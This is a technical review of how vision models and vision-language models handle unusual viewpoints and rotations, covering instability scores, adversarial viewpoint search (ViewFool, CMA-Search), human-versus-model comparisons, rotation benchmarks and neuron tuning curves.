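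Most users have only one picture of an object, so they can't compare it with neighbouring views. Michalkiewicz and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier on each model's features to predict whether a single picture showed an unstable view. To avoid near-duplicates, they kept only the most unstable view in each neighbourhood. Accuracy on new objects was 82 to 97 per cent for the turntable pictures and 72 to 77 per cent for CO3D. Always answering "stable" would be right for 97 per cent of all views, so these accuracies are informative only if the test contained a much larger share of unstable views.

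### Accidental and out-of-distribution views

The edge-on view of the painting is accidental. Its features differ from those of neighbouring views because the painting looks like a thin strip from the edge but becomes a recognisable surface when the camera moves slightly to either side. A side table has no such view, and the study found no unstable views for the side table it shows.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) view can be unstable even though the object's structure is visible. Examples include a high-backed cushion seen from an uncommon angle and a mattress that looks like a closed laptop from the front. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute the laptop confusion to training data in which closed laptops are much more common from that angle than mattresses.

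To separate accidental views from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones, the researchers divided each model's unstable views into two clusters by their features. They labelled the tighter cluster accidental, because objects that collapse to a line or a flat strip look alike, and the looser one OOD. They compared these labels with a human annotator's for 1,000 accidental and 1,000 other views. The labels agreed in 78.3 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 68.84 per cent for CLIP to 88.19 per cent for DINO. Treating every unstable view as accidental raised the average to 89.8 per cent. The features are therefore better for detecting unstable views than for determining why they are unstable, and many of the views labelled OOD are probably accidental.

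The labels are even less precise on CO3D, where the accidental cluster includes frames in which something temporarily blocks the object, and the OOD cluster includes blurred frames.

### Accuracy on stable and unstable views

CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was lower for OOD views than for stable ones, and lowest for accidental views.

| Pictures and measure | Stable | OOD | Accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
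| Turntable, top-1 | 40.23% | 22.47% | 0.84% |
| Turntable, top-5 | 68.74% | 42.56% | 3.00% |
| Turntable, top-10 | 79.97% | 56.05% | 4.85% |
| CO3D, top-1 | 78.58% | 68.45% | 48.36% |
| CO3D, top-5 | 93.77% | 90.45% | 75.49% |

Top-5 accuracy is the fairest measure for the turntable pictures because several product categories overlap. On accidental views, CLIP's top-5 accuracy is 3.00 per cent, below the 4.9 per cent expected from random guessing among 103 categories. When the product appears as a thin strip, CLIP's image features must be closer to the features of other objects' names than to those of the product's name.

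These gaps do not measure the effect of viewpoint alone. Flat products such as wall art have edge-on views and bulky ones don't, so the three groups contain different mixtures of objects. Comparing stable and unstable views of the same products would remove that difference.

The gap is much smaller on CO3D, possibly because its 50 categories are distinct. A half-blocked object may also still show enough to identify it, and the surroundings may help.

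Most of CLIP's errors on an orbit come from stable views because there are many more of them. On CO3D, 97 per cent of views are stable, and their error rate is about 21 per cent. Even if all the remaining views were accidental, with an error rate of 52 per cent, more than nine-tenths of the errors would be on stable views. The instability score is useful for finding risky viewpoints, but a low score is weak evidence that a label is right.

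Michalkiewicz and colleagues also trained a single linear layer on each model's features and tested it on new objects. Top-1 accuracy on the turntable pictures was 90 to 99 per cent for stable views, 73 to 90 per cent for OOD views and 63 to 80 per cent for accidental views. CLIP had the lowest accuracy on accidental views, at 63.19 per cent, but this is still far above its zero-shot result. Its features for these views must therefore contain information about the category that zero-shot classification, which compares them with category names, does not use. The trained layer could, for example, learn which products in this catalogue tend to appear as thin strips.

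### Agreement between models

The study measured agreement between models by intersection over union, which is the number of views that both models put in a category divided by the number that at least one of them put there. The average over pairs of models was 0.99 for stable views, 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for OOD views.

The 0.99 agreement on stable views is less impressive than it looks, because two models that each label 97 per cent of views stable would have an agreement of at least 0.94 even if they had no unstable view in common.

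For two lists of equal length, a score of 0.52 means that about two-thirds of one model's accidental views are on the other's list. This overlap is substantial for such rare views, and it fits the explanation that accidental views depend on the object's shape and the camera's position, which are the same for every model. A score of 0.12 means an overlap of about a fifth. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' training data, architectures and training methods. Errors in separating the two kinds of view probably contribute too. If one model's clusters put an edge-on painting among the OOD views and another's put it among the accidental ones, both scores fall.

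### Errors that no classifier could avoid

If a painting, a mirror and a whiteboard all appear as the same grey strip, no classifier can tell them apart from that picture. It can only choose the most likely class. Let $P(k \mid x)$ be the share of pictures identical to $x$ that show class $k$. A classifier that receives only $x$ cannot be right more often than

$$\max_k P(k \mid x) .$$

If 60 per cent of such strips were paintings, 25 per cent mirrors and 15 per cent whiteboards (invented figures), the best possible accuracy would be 60 per cent. A classifier could reach it by always answering "painting", so this accuracy would reflect the mix of products rather than recognition of the object. Accuracy is limited in the same way on CO3D frames in which something completely covers the object.

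Errors on OOD views are avoidable when the image contains enough information to identify the object, as it often does for an upright cushion seen from an unusual side. Other errors are harder to classify as avoidable. A mattress seen from the front, with nothing nearby to show its size, may have much the same outline as a closed laptop, which would make "laptop" a reasonable guess.

A second picture can provide information missing from the first. If the first is an accidental view, moving the camera a few degrees to one side may be enough, which is practical for a robot or a person with a phone. A classifier with only one picture would need to indicate that its answer is unreliable, and Michalkiewicz and colleagues propose that future models output a measure of reliability along with their features.

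### A 2025 test of larger camera movements

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, the December 2025 study that tested DINOv3, SigLIP2 and five other models, examines larger steps around the object. It measures segmentation, not classification, and keeps the models' weights fixed. A memory stored feature vectors for small patches of reference pictures, along with each patch's class. For each patch of a new picture, the program found the 30 most similar stored patches and combined their classes. The test therefore shows whether a model's features for part of a sofa still resemble its features for other parts of sofas after the camera has moved.

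The pictures cover 15 categories, including sofas, toilets and toy dragons, at seven angles from 0 to 90 degrees. In the easy setting, the memory held views at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, and the test used the angles in between. In the extreme setting, the memory held only the view at 0 degrees, and the test used the other six angles. The scores are again intersection over union, this time between predicted and true regions, averaged over the 15 categories and the background.

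| Model | Easy | Extreme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 0.036 |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 0.096 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 0.035 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 0.054 |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 0.205 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 | 0.147 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 0.083 |

SigLIP2 scored low in the extreme setting mostly because its score was low to begin with. Its score fell less than DINO's, so it is less sensitive to viewpoint than its rank suggests. The standard deviations, between 0.13 and 0.17, are larger than most of the differences between models, so small gaps in the table mean little.

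The study defined a breaking point as a 15-degree step that lowers a model's score by at least a tenth of its value at 0 degrees. Only TIPS had one, between 15 and 30 degrees, although C-RADIOv2 came close with a drop of 0.097. Scores fell fastest at small angles and then leveled off, so they dropped more over the first 30 degrees of camera movement than over the next 30.

This differs from the sudden jumps that the instability score detects. The segmentation scores are averaged over many objects, so a sharp change at one object's edge-on view can disappear. It could also fall between the 15-degree steps.

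### ViewFool: learning where a classifier fails

A regular orbit can miss failures between its sampled views or above and below its path. Random pose search covers more of the space, but most of the poses it tries are arbitrary. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) instead used the classifier's errors to guide the camera.

One method starts with photographs of an object taken from known camera positions and trains a neural radiance field (NeRF) on them. A NeRF is a small network that stores a scene as colour and density at every point in space. To render a new view, a program follows a ray through each pixel and combines the colours along it. This gives a digital copy of the object without a hand-made 3D model.

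ViewFool does not look for a single bad setting $v$ of the camera's three angles and three shifts. It learns a probability distribution $p(v)$ over settings:

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[ L(f(R(v)), y) \big] + \lambda H(p) .$$

$R(v)$ is the rendered picture, $f$ is the classifier and $y$ is the right class. The loss $L$ is high when the classifier gives $y$ a low probability. The entropy $H$ of the distribution $p$ is larger when $p$ is more spread out, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy term. Without the entropy term, the best solution would put all the probability on the single worst viewpoint.

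A single viewpoint that causes an error would be of little use in practice, because nobody can place a real camera exactly and the error might come from a flaw in the NeRF copy rather than from the view. Both concerns are weaker if a whole region of viewpoints causes errors.

The distribution of viewpoints is a Gaussian, transformed to stay within fixed limits. At each of 100 steps, the program draws 50 viewpoints, renders and classifies them, and shifts the distribution towards those with high loss. This method needs only the classifier's outputs, whereas computing exact gradients through the renderer would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of memory for one picture of 400 × 400 pixels.

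Dong and colleagues tested ViewFool on 100 realistic 3D models from ImageNet classes, each with its own NeRF. ResNet-50 and a vision transformer classified about 80 per cent of the ordinary views correctly. When the camera could rotate and shift, random search had a 54 per cent success rate in fooling ResNet-50 and 48 per cent for the transformer. ViewFool's learned distributions raised the rates to 89 and 82 per cent. Against ResNet-50, the rate was 55 per cent with shifts alone and 84 per cent with rotations alone, so the camera's angle mattered much more than its position within the chosen limits.

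The entropy term worked as intended. Dong and colleagues took the best viewpoint found for each object and rendered the original 3D model from it instead of the NeRF. The transformer misclassified 88 per cent of these pictures when the search used the term and 77 per cent when it did not. ResNet-50 misclassified 91 per cent with the term and 87 per cent without it.

ViewFool limited the camera so that people could still recognise the objects, but limits on angle do not exclude accidental views. For example, a thin object can appear edge-on at an ordinary camera height. Some of ViewFool's successes may therefore be errors that no classifier could avoid, and we cannot tell how many from the success rates alone.

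Dong and colleagues collected views that caused classification errors into a test set, ImageNet-V, and ran 40 classifiers on it. Accuracy fell significantly across a range of architectures and training methods, which shows that the classifiers share many of their weak viewpoints. The drop does not indicate how accurate they would be on a normal orbit, because the views were chosen for causing errors.

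If a classifier fails on an object from the left and from the right but not from the front, a single Gaussian must either cover only one side or assign probability to the views in between that the classifier gets right. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, plotted ResNet-50's loss against yaw and pitch and found several separate failing regions for one object. Their method, GMVFool, learns a mixture of Gaussians that can cover such regions at once, and a faster kind of NeRF helps it run 160 times as fast as ViewFool. They used it to build ImageNet-V+, which has nearly 100,000 pictures, ten times as many as ImageNet-V, and to supply failing views for training.

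### CMA-Search and the role of biased training data

The classifiers in ViewFool's tests were trained on ordinary photographs, so the failing views might have been rare in training. Madan, Sasaki and colleagues tested this explanation in *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting* (2021), using training images in which no camera angle was more common than another.

Each of 11 categories, such as chairs, knives and guitars, had 40 3D models, and each model was rendered in 1,000 pictures. Every picture had a random camera position, aim, tilt and lens angle, and between one and four random lights. Upside-down chairs were as common as upright ones. All the objects had the same plain material and the same background, so a classifier could not use texture or scenery to identify the category. The test pictures came from the same random process.

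CMA-Search starts from a test picture that the network classifies correctly. It draws several slightly different cameras from a Gaussian centred on the original camera, renders a picture with each and classifies it. If any picture gets a wrong label, the search ends. Otherwise, it keeps the cameras that most lowered the probability of the right class and uses them to update the Gaussian for the next round. The update changes both the Gaussian's centre and its covariance matrix, which determines the directions in which it spreads. The search stops after 15 rounds if it has found no wrong label.

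For ResNet-18, it found an error near a correctly classified view in 71 per cent of cases, with less than 3.6 per cent change in camera position. Changing the lights instead of the camera led to an error in 33 per cent of cases. The last column shows the average change in camera parameters, taken from a later version of the paper by Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*.

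| Network | Accuracy on random views | Error found by moving the camera | Error found by shifting the picture | Average camera change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 18% | 1.83% |
| CNN with added blur | 82% | 45% | 10% | 2.32% |
| CNN designed for exact shift invariance | 80% | 53% | 4% | 2.22% |
| Vision transformer | 58% | 85% | 53% | 1.34% |

The two CNNs designed to handle shifts handled them well, but when the camera moved in three dimensions, about half of their correct answers still had an error at a nearby camera position.

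The percentages make some of the changes sound smaller than they are because they are relative to the full range of camera settings, in which the camera could be anywhere from 0.5 to 8 units from the object. In the four examples with printed coordinates, the camera moves about 1 to 12 degrees around the object. A 12-degree change is modest, but a person would notice it.

Before any search began, ResNet-18 already misclassified a quarter of random views and the transformer more than 40 per cent, so it is not surprising that a targeted search soon found an error. Each rate in the later version comes from 20 starting pictures, with the test repeated ten times. This is enough data to separate 45 from 85 per cent but not to rank networks a few points apart.

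Madan and colleagues also applied the search to ImageNet photographs, using a program that generates slightly shifted views from a single picture. They found errors by a ResNet and by CLIP, including a confusion between a macaque and a baboon. They report selected examples without a failure rate. It is also unclear whether the generated pictures resemble the training photographs closely enough to count as in-distribution.

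The rendered pictures are the stronger evidence, and they show that biased training data cannot fully explain the errors. Madan and colleagues conclude that unbiased data and shift-invariant architectures are ["necessary, but not sufficient"]. Bias may still explain where errors concentrate. Errors in Madan and colleagues' tests were spread over all camera positions and tilts with no clear pattern, whereas Abbas and Deny's networks, trained on photographs, did worst far from the upright view.

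Unbiased data can also be sparse. Splitting the range of each of the ten camera parameters in half gives 1,024 combinations, without counting changes in lighting, but there are only 1,000 pictures of each object. A test view generated by the same random process as the training views could therefore have no close match among them.

Madan and colleagues found some support for this in a much simpler task, telling apart points from two separate boxes. With enough training points, networks became resistant to the search, but going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the number needed almost a hundredfold. With 500 dimensions, even 10 million points were too few. Their explanation is that in many dimensions, most points lie close to the true class boundary, so a small mistake in the learned boundary affects many of them.

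It is less clear that this explanation applies to pictures of objects. Madan and colleagues could plot the errors beside the true boundary between the boxes, but they could not do this for object categories because the boundary between them is hard to define. In one of their examples, the network labels a knife "guitar" after a small camera movement that does not make the knife any more like a guitar.

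## How people and vision-language models cope with unusual views

People name objects in unusual poses almost perfectly when they can look for as long as they like. Of the vision-language models (VLMs) in a 2024 comparison, only Google's Gemini 1.5 models came close. VLMs do much worse at judging how far an object has turned or predicting what a picture would show after a turn.

### The same pictures for people and networks

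Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, made the comparison with people that Abbas and Deny had called for. They used 3D models of 51 objects from different ImageNet classes, leaving out objects with no clear upright pose, such as pens. They also required that Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, the most robust network in Abbas and Deny's ranking, name each object correctly when it was upright. They then rendered 180 random rotations of each object on an empty background and kept one that EfficientNet named correctly and one that it got wrong. EfficientNet made no errors on six of the objects, so the set has 51 upright images, 51 rotated images that EfficientNet got right and 45 that it got wrong.

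Each of these 147 images came with two possible names. The wrong name was EfficientNet's incorrect answer or, if EfficientNet was right, usually its second choice. Twelve observers saw each image for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150. A mask of flickering coloured checks followed for half a second, and then the two names appeared. Later, the observers saw the same images again with no time limit and took two seconds on average to answer. Each person saw an object in only one pose, because recognising it in one pose makes it easier to recognise in another.

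Most of the VLMs received the image with the two names as options A and B. Five pure vision networks, which take no text, were also given the same test, and the name with the higher score counted as their answer.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five pure vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
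| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The networks' average of 67.1 per cent corresponds to recognising about a third of the rotated objects and guessing on the rest. Claude 3 Opus could score below the 50 per cent expected from guessing because a reply that matched neither option counted as wrong.

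EfficientNet was not among the five networks, but it affected their results because almost half of the rotated images were ones it had failed on. The five networks averaged 54.2 per cent on those images and 80.0 per cent on the ones EfficientNet got right. On this easier half, SWAG scored 82 per cent and people with unlimited time scored nearly 100. These images favour networks, which tend to succeed on the same images as EfficientNet, although its second choice may also be a wrong answer they are unusually likely to pick. The gap between people and pure vision networks is therefore real, but smaller than the overall averages suggest. Ollikka and colleagues, citing Abbas and Deny, put EfficientNet's failure rate on unusual poses at 14.5 per cent. If EfficientNet had failed on only that share of the test images, the five networks would have averaged about 76 per cent.

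Because the background was empty, the drop in accuracy from upright to rotated images must come from the rotation. The networks scored between 91.1 and 100 per cent on objects turned by only 10 degrees, so the renders were not the problem. However, the test does not show how people or models perform when the background contains helpful or misleading cues.

Gemini's result needs more caution because the 3D models were available online. Gemini may have seen them in training, and Google has published too little about its training data to settle this. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the question. On the images that EfficientNet got wrong, a different prompt lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95 to 91 per cent and raised GPT-4o's from 76 to 78. With 96 rotated images, each answer changes accuracy by about one percentage point, so the test cannot show whether Gemini 1.5 Flash is more or less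 accurate than people.

All these VLMs date from 2024 or earlier. A search of preprints found no test of whether current frontier models can name objects in unusual poses. The older scores are a poor guide to newer models, because related abilities have changed quickly. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can combine several views. On one of its 3D tasks, accuracy rose from 6.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 56.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

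### What people do with the extra time

Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people need additional mental processes to recognise objects in unusual poses. Their best evidence is the comparison between exposures of 40 and 150 milliseconds, because only the exposure time and the group of observers changed. The longer exposure raised accuracy by 18.6 points on rotated objects and by 7.8 points on upright ones. Part of the gap between these gains is a ceiling effect, since accuracy on upright objects reached 98.0 per cent at 150 milliseconds.

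The further rise to 98.9 per cent is harder to interpret. The observers had already seen the images, the two names were on the screen from the start, and there was no mask. Ollikka and colleagues expect that the earlier look had a negligible effect because the task was so easy without a time limit. But it may have been easy partly because of that earlier look. The statistical tests also imply that the 98.9 per cent comes from the group that had first seen the images for 150 milliseconds, which was often long enough to recognise them.

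The extra time could help in several ways:

- **More evidence.** Visual signals are noisy, and fine detail reaches the brain's visual areas at a different time from coarse shape. A longer look gives the brain more to work with, even if it processes the image in the same way throughout.
- **Feedback within the visual system.** Later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. Studies cited by Ollikka and colleagues suggest that this begins after about 80 milliseconds and that a mask disrupts it, which fits the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds.
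- **Eye movements and other brain areas.** With unlimited time, people can look at one part of the object after another. These processes probably begin too late to explain the improvement at 150 milliseconds.

The experiment cannot separate the first two explanations, because a 40-millisecond exposure shortens both the time the image is visible and the time before the mask appears. A follow-up experiment could separate them by keeping the exposure at 40 milliseconds and delaying the mask. If accuracy rose, processing after the image disappeared would be part of the explanation.

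Older work supports the idea that the brain works harder the further an object is turned. Ollikka and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Pierre Jolicoeur in which the time people took to name sketches of everyday objects grew in proportion to the angle from upright. The 2024 experiment shows that viewing time matters, but it does not show that people mentally rotate the object.

### Whether people and networks make the same errors

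At 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate on rotated objects as the pure vision networks. To find out whether they failed on the same images, Ollikka and colleagues used error consistency, also known as Cohen's kappa. Let $c_{obs}$ be the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is

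$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2) ,$$

and error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}} .$$

If two observers are each right 70 per cent of the time, they should agree on 58 per cent of images by chance. If they actually agree on 79 per cent, $\kappa$ is 0.5. A value of 1 means they are right and wrong on the same images.

The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another's than with people's (p = 0.0004). The images EfficientNet got wrong were also much harder for the other networks, but not significantly harder for people, even when their time was limited. Most of the VLMs had trouble with those images too. Accuracy was 18 points lower for GPT-4o and 32 points lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but less than 5 points lower for the Gemini models.

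Guessing probably makes people and networks look more different than they are. Suppose a person recognises 40 per cent of the images and guesses the rest, scoring 70 per cent, and a network also scores 70 per cent and is right on every image the person recognises. They would agree on 70 per cent of images, but $\kappa$ would be only 0.29. The choice of images also raises consistency among the networks, because it mixes images that are hard for networks with easy ones. The p-value was calculated as if the 30 pairs of observers were independent, but the pairs come from only five networks and four groups of three people.

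People and networks sometimes failed on different images. All five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs resemble matches, while most people recognised it even at 40 milliseconds. People had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, which has a similar outline, but the networks identified the image correctly. Ollikka and colleagues infer that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on details. They acknowledge that testing this properly would require changing an object's texture and structure independently.

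### Judging which way a picture has turned

A model can name an upside-down bus without detecting that the bus is rotated 180 degrees, so rotation tests measure a different ability from naming tests.

Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, rotated whole photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees counter-clockwise and asked models to choose the angle. These are the results for the smaller set of 50 photographs, with a plain question and no request for step-by-step reasoning.

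| Observer | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |

People's scores are high partly because the researchers discarded photographs that at least two of the three human evaluators got wrong. This filtering doesn't explain the models' particular difficulty with sideways pictures. A model that could tell a picture was sideways, but not which way, would average 50 per cent across the 90- and 270-degree versions. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored close to that.

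When Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4o only whether a sideways photograph had been turned clockwise or counter-clockwise, its answer was "counter-clockwise" more than 80 per cent of the time, whichever way the photograph had been turned. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,000 other photographs raised its accuracy on upside-down pictures to about 80 per cent. But whenever its accuracy improved at 90 degrees, it fell at 270 degrees, and vice versa.

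GPT-4o did much better with a voting method. The program turned each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, prompted GPT-4o for the angle each time, subtracted the added turn and took the most common result. One of the four versions is always upright and another upside down, and GPT-4o usually identifies both correctly. Its accuracy rose from 65 to 88 per cent at 90 degrees and from 21 to 86 per cent at 270 degrees, but fell by 1 point on upright pictures and by 5 points on upside-down ones. The method needs four answers per picture and assumes that the possible angles are known.

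Turning a picture can also affect how well models answer questions about its content. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) turned most of the camera views in robot scenes upside down and tested models on spatial relations. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 18.73 points, the largest drop among the models tested. The questions tested spatial reasoning, so they don't show whether GPT-5 could still name the objects.

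### Judging how far an object has turned

RotBench used in-plane rotation. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied out-of-plane rotation with OR-Bench, a set of 2,109 questions about 73 household products. The pictures come from the Amazon turntable collection described earlier, so the exact angle between any two views is known. Twelve VLMs answered eight kinds of question, and five people answered a sample of the same questions.

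| Task | Chance | Average of 12 VLMs | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 50% | 87.8% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 33.3% | 40.5% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Is it under, equal to or over 90°? | 33.3% | 37.9% | 40.3% | 93.3% |

The first task is easier than it looks because the two pictures were identical when the object had not turned, so a model could answer correctly by checking whether anything had changed. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) used a harder comparison, where the second picture showed either a rotated copy of the first letter or a different letter. Qwen2.5-VL-32B recognised only 5.34 per cent of the true rotations of printed letters, because it nearly always answered "no".

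Checking for identical pictures also helps in judging the size of the turn. A program that answered "small" for identical pictures and chose "medium" or "large" at random for the rest would score 44.4 per cent, more than the average VLM. GPT-5.4 scored higher, at 53.1 per cent, but still far below people, at 88.9 per cent.

The exact-angle task had nine possible answers from 0 to 180 degrees, each correct equally often. People were right 56.5 per cent of the time, and their errors were usually small, such as confusing 30 with 45 degrees. The models mostly answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees, a failure that Wang and colleagues call canonical-angle collapse. These three angles were correct a third of the time, but they made up 91.8 to 99.6 per cent of answers from the three open models the researchers examined most closely, 82.0 per cent from GPT-4o and 68.9 per cent from GPT-5.4.

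For the three open models, the preference seems to come largely from language. When the researchers removed the pictures, at least 97.5 per cent of the answers were still 0, 90 or 180 degrees. With the pictures, the models reliably recognised a turn of zero and answered 90 degrees for most of the rest. A model that always answered 0 for identical pictures and 90 for different ones would score 22.2 per cent, as four of the 12 VLMs did.

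Wang and colleagues trained linear probes to find out whether the models contain information that is missing from their answers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input while the model stays fixed. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and tested them on objects that the probes had not seen in training. Probes that used the activations just before the answer scored 15.4 to 31.5 for the size of the turn, 17.3 to 19.2 points better than the models' own answers. For the exact angle, probes and models differed by at most 1.4 points.

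The models therefore seem to hold some coarse information about rotation that they fail to use, but little usable information about the exact angle. Part of the probes' success may again come from identical pictures, since the simple program described above would score 16.7 on this scale. Unlike the models, the probes were also trained on the task. This second concern is reduced by a further test, in which probes trained on a separate collection of objects still beat the models' own answers on the size of the turn by 3.7 to 22.8 points.

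Wang and colleagues then trained a small decoder to estimate the size of the turn from a model's visual activations and added its estimate to the question as text. This raised accuracy on the size of the turn by 21.8 to 28.4 points in three open models, without changing the models' weights. Adding estimates from mismatched examples slightly lowered the average score across the eight tasks, so the improvement depended on the content of the added text.

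OR-Bench limited answers to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), so its scores do not measure what GPT-5.4 could do with long written reasoning. Models may also judge orientation better when they have more views. *VISTA* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 at least six views of each of 68 appliances and appliance parts, and the model identified both the front and the top correctly in 92.65 per cent of cases, compared with 55.88 per cent for GPT-4o.

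### Predicting what a turned picture would show

One OR-Bench task gave models a picture of an object and a written description of a rotation, such as 150 degrees clockwise, and asked which of four pictures showed the result. GPT-5.4 was right 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing and 87.2 per cent for people.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*. Their test, ROTOUTBENCH, includes 342 strings made from b, d, p, q, 6 and 9, each of which becomes another character in the set when turned upside down. To predict the result of a 180-degree turn, a reader has to reverse the order of the characters and replace each one, so "6b" becomes "q9". Nine open models had to read the original string, read the rotated string in a separate picture, and predict the rotated string from the original picture.

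Seven of the models read both versions correctly about 90 per cent of the time or more, but the best prediction score among all nine was 6.14 per cent. Stating the rule in the prompt did not help, and neither did telling the models not to copy the visible string. The six models that also took the test as plain text scored at most 3.22 per cent, so they can't reliably carry out the reversal and replacement even when they have the characters as text.

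The other part of ROTOUTBENCH has 68 pictures whose meaning changes when they are turned upside down. Models identified the rotated version in 41 to 59 per cent of cases when shown it, but predicted it from the original in only 9 to 26 per cent. The pictures are unusual by design, and the study has no human scores, so it is unclear how hard the predictions would be for people. All nine models are fairly small, and none is a frontier model.

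In one of them, Qwen3.5-VL-9B, the researchers compared activations during prediction with activations in other conditions. The closest match was the model reading the rotated picture with a prompt that also mentioned rotation. In the last layers, however, the original string scored higher than the rotated one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may partly work out the rotated string and then fail to output it. But the prediction task and its closest match both included a picture and mentioned rotation, so the similarity may not reflect the rotated string. A control with the original picture and the same wording could help separate these explanations.

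## What individual neurons do as the view changes

The instability score covers a model's whole feature vector. Researchers examine neurons one at a time to find out which respond to an object from every side and which respond to only one view of it.

### Tuning curves and key neurons

A tuning curve plots one neuron's activation against the viewing angle. A high, flat curve means the neuron responds to the object from every side, while a single peak means it responds to one view and those near it.

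A key neuron is one whose activation, multiplied by the weight of its connection to a class, adds most to that class's score. In a network that averages its last features before scoring, neuron $j$ adds

$$c_{kj}(v) = w_{kj}\, \bar{h}_j(v)$$

to the score of class $k$ at view $v$, where $\bar{h}_j(v)$ is the neuron's average activation over the picture and $w_{kj}$ is its weight for that class. The score is the sum of these contributions and a constant, so the ranking of neurons is exact in the last layer. In earlier layers it is only approximate, because non-linear steps lie between the neuron and the score.

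An experimenter can record both over an orbit:

1. Render the object on a plain background every 5 degrees, with the distance, light and camera height fixed. This gives 72 pictures.
2. Run each picture through the network and store the average activation of every neuron in the last layer.
3. Plot each neuron's 72 activations against the angle to get its tuning curve.
4. Multiply the activations by the weights for the class and rank the neurons at each angle.
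5. Repeat the procedure with other objects, because a neuron that responds to a bicycle from every side may respond to a pram as well.

The table shows an invented network with two neurons. The frame neuron has a weight of 1 for "bicycle" and 0 for "unicycle". The wheel neuron has a weight of 0.8 for both. "Unicycle" also has a constant of 0.5.

| | Side view (0°) | 45° | End-on (90°) |
|---|---|---|---|
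| Frame neuron, activation | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Wheel neuron, activation | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Score for "bicycle" | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Score for "unicycle" | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The wheel neuron has a flat tuning curve and adds 1.2 to the bicycle score at every angle. At 90 degrees it is the key neuron for "bicycle", since the frame neuron adds only 0.2. But it adds the same 1.2 to "unicycle", so it has no effect on which class wins. The label changes at 90 degrees because the frame neuron's activation has dropped. To explain a change of label, it is therefore better to rank neurons by what they add to the difference between the two competing scores, $(w_{kj} - w_{mj})\,\bar{h}_j(v)$, where $m$ is the rival class.

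### View-tuned cells in monkeys

Tuning curves come from neuroscience. In *Shape representation in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys* (1995), Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio recorded from 970 cells in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, a brain area that monkeys need for recognising objects. During the recordings, the animals recognised computer-generated objects. Some were bent wires and others were lumpy blobs, and none resembled anything the monkeys knew.

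In each round, a monkey first saw the target object from one side, rocking 15 degrees each way. It then saw up to ten still pictures and pressed one lever if the picture showed the target, from any side, and another if it showed a different object. A session used 30 views of the target, 12 degrees apart, and 60 to 120 distractor objects, usually of the same kind. For nearly all the recordings, the researchers used objects that the monkeys could already recognise from any view. The monkeys identified more than 95 per cent of the target views of these objects, with a false alarm rate below 5 per cent.

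Of the 970 cells, 796 responded to pictures. Sixty-one of these were tuned to one or two views of a particular object, and responded significantly more to views near the preferred ones than to any distractor. Only three responded to a particular object from every side. View-tuned cells therefore outnumbered view-invariant ones by about 20 to one among the cells that singled out an object, but they made up less than 8 per cent of the cells that responded to pictures.

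Logothetis and colleagues fitted the tuning curves with a Gaussian,

$$r(\theta) = r_0 + c\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\theta - \theta_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) ,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the preferred view, $r_0$ the background activity, $c$ the height of the peak and $\sigma$ its width. The average width was about 29 degrees for both kinds of object. At 29 degrees from the preferred view, such a cell keeps 61 per cent of its peak response above background, and at 58 degrees it keeps 14 per cent.

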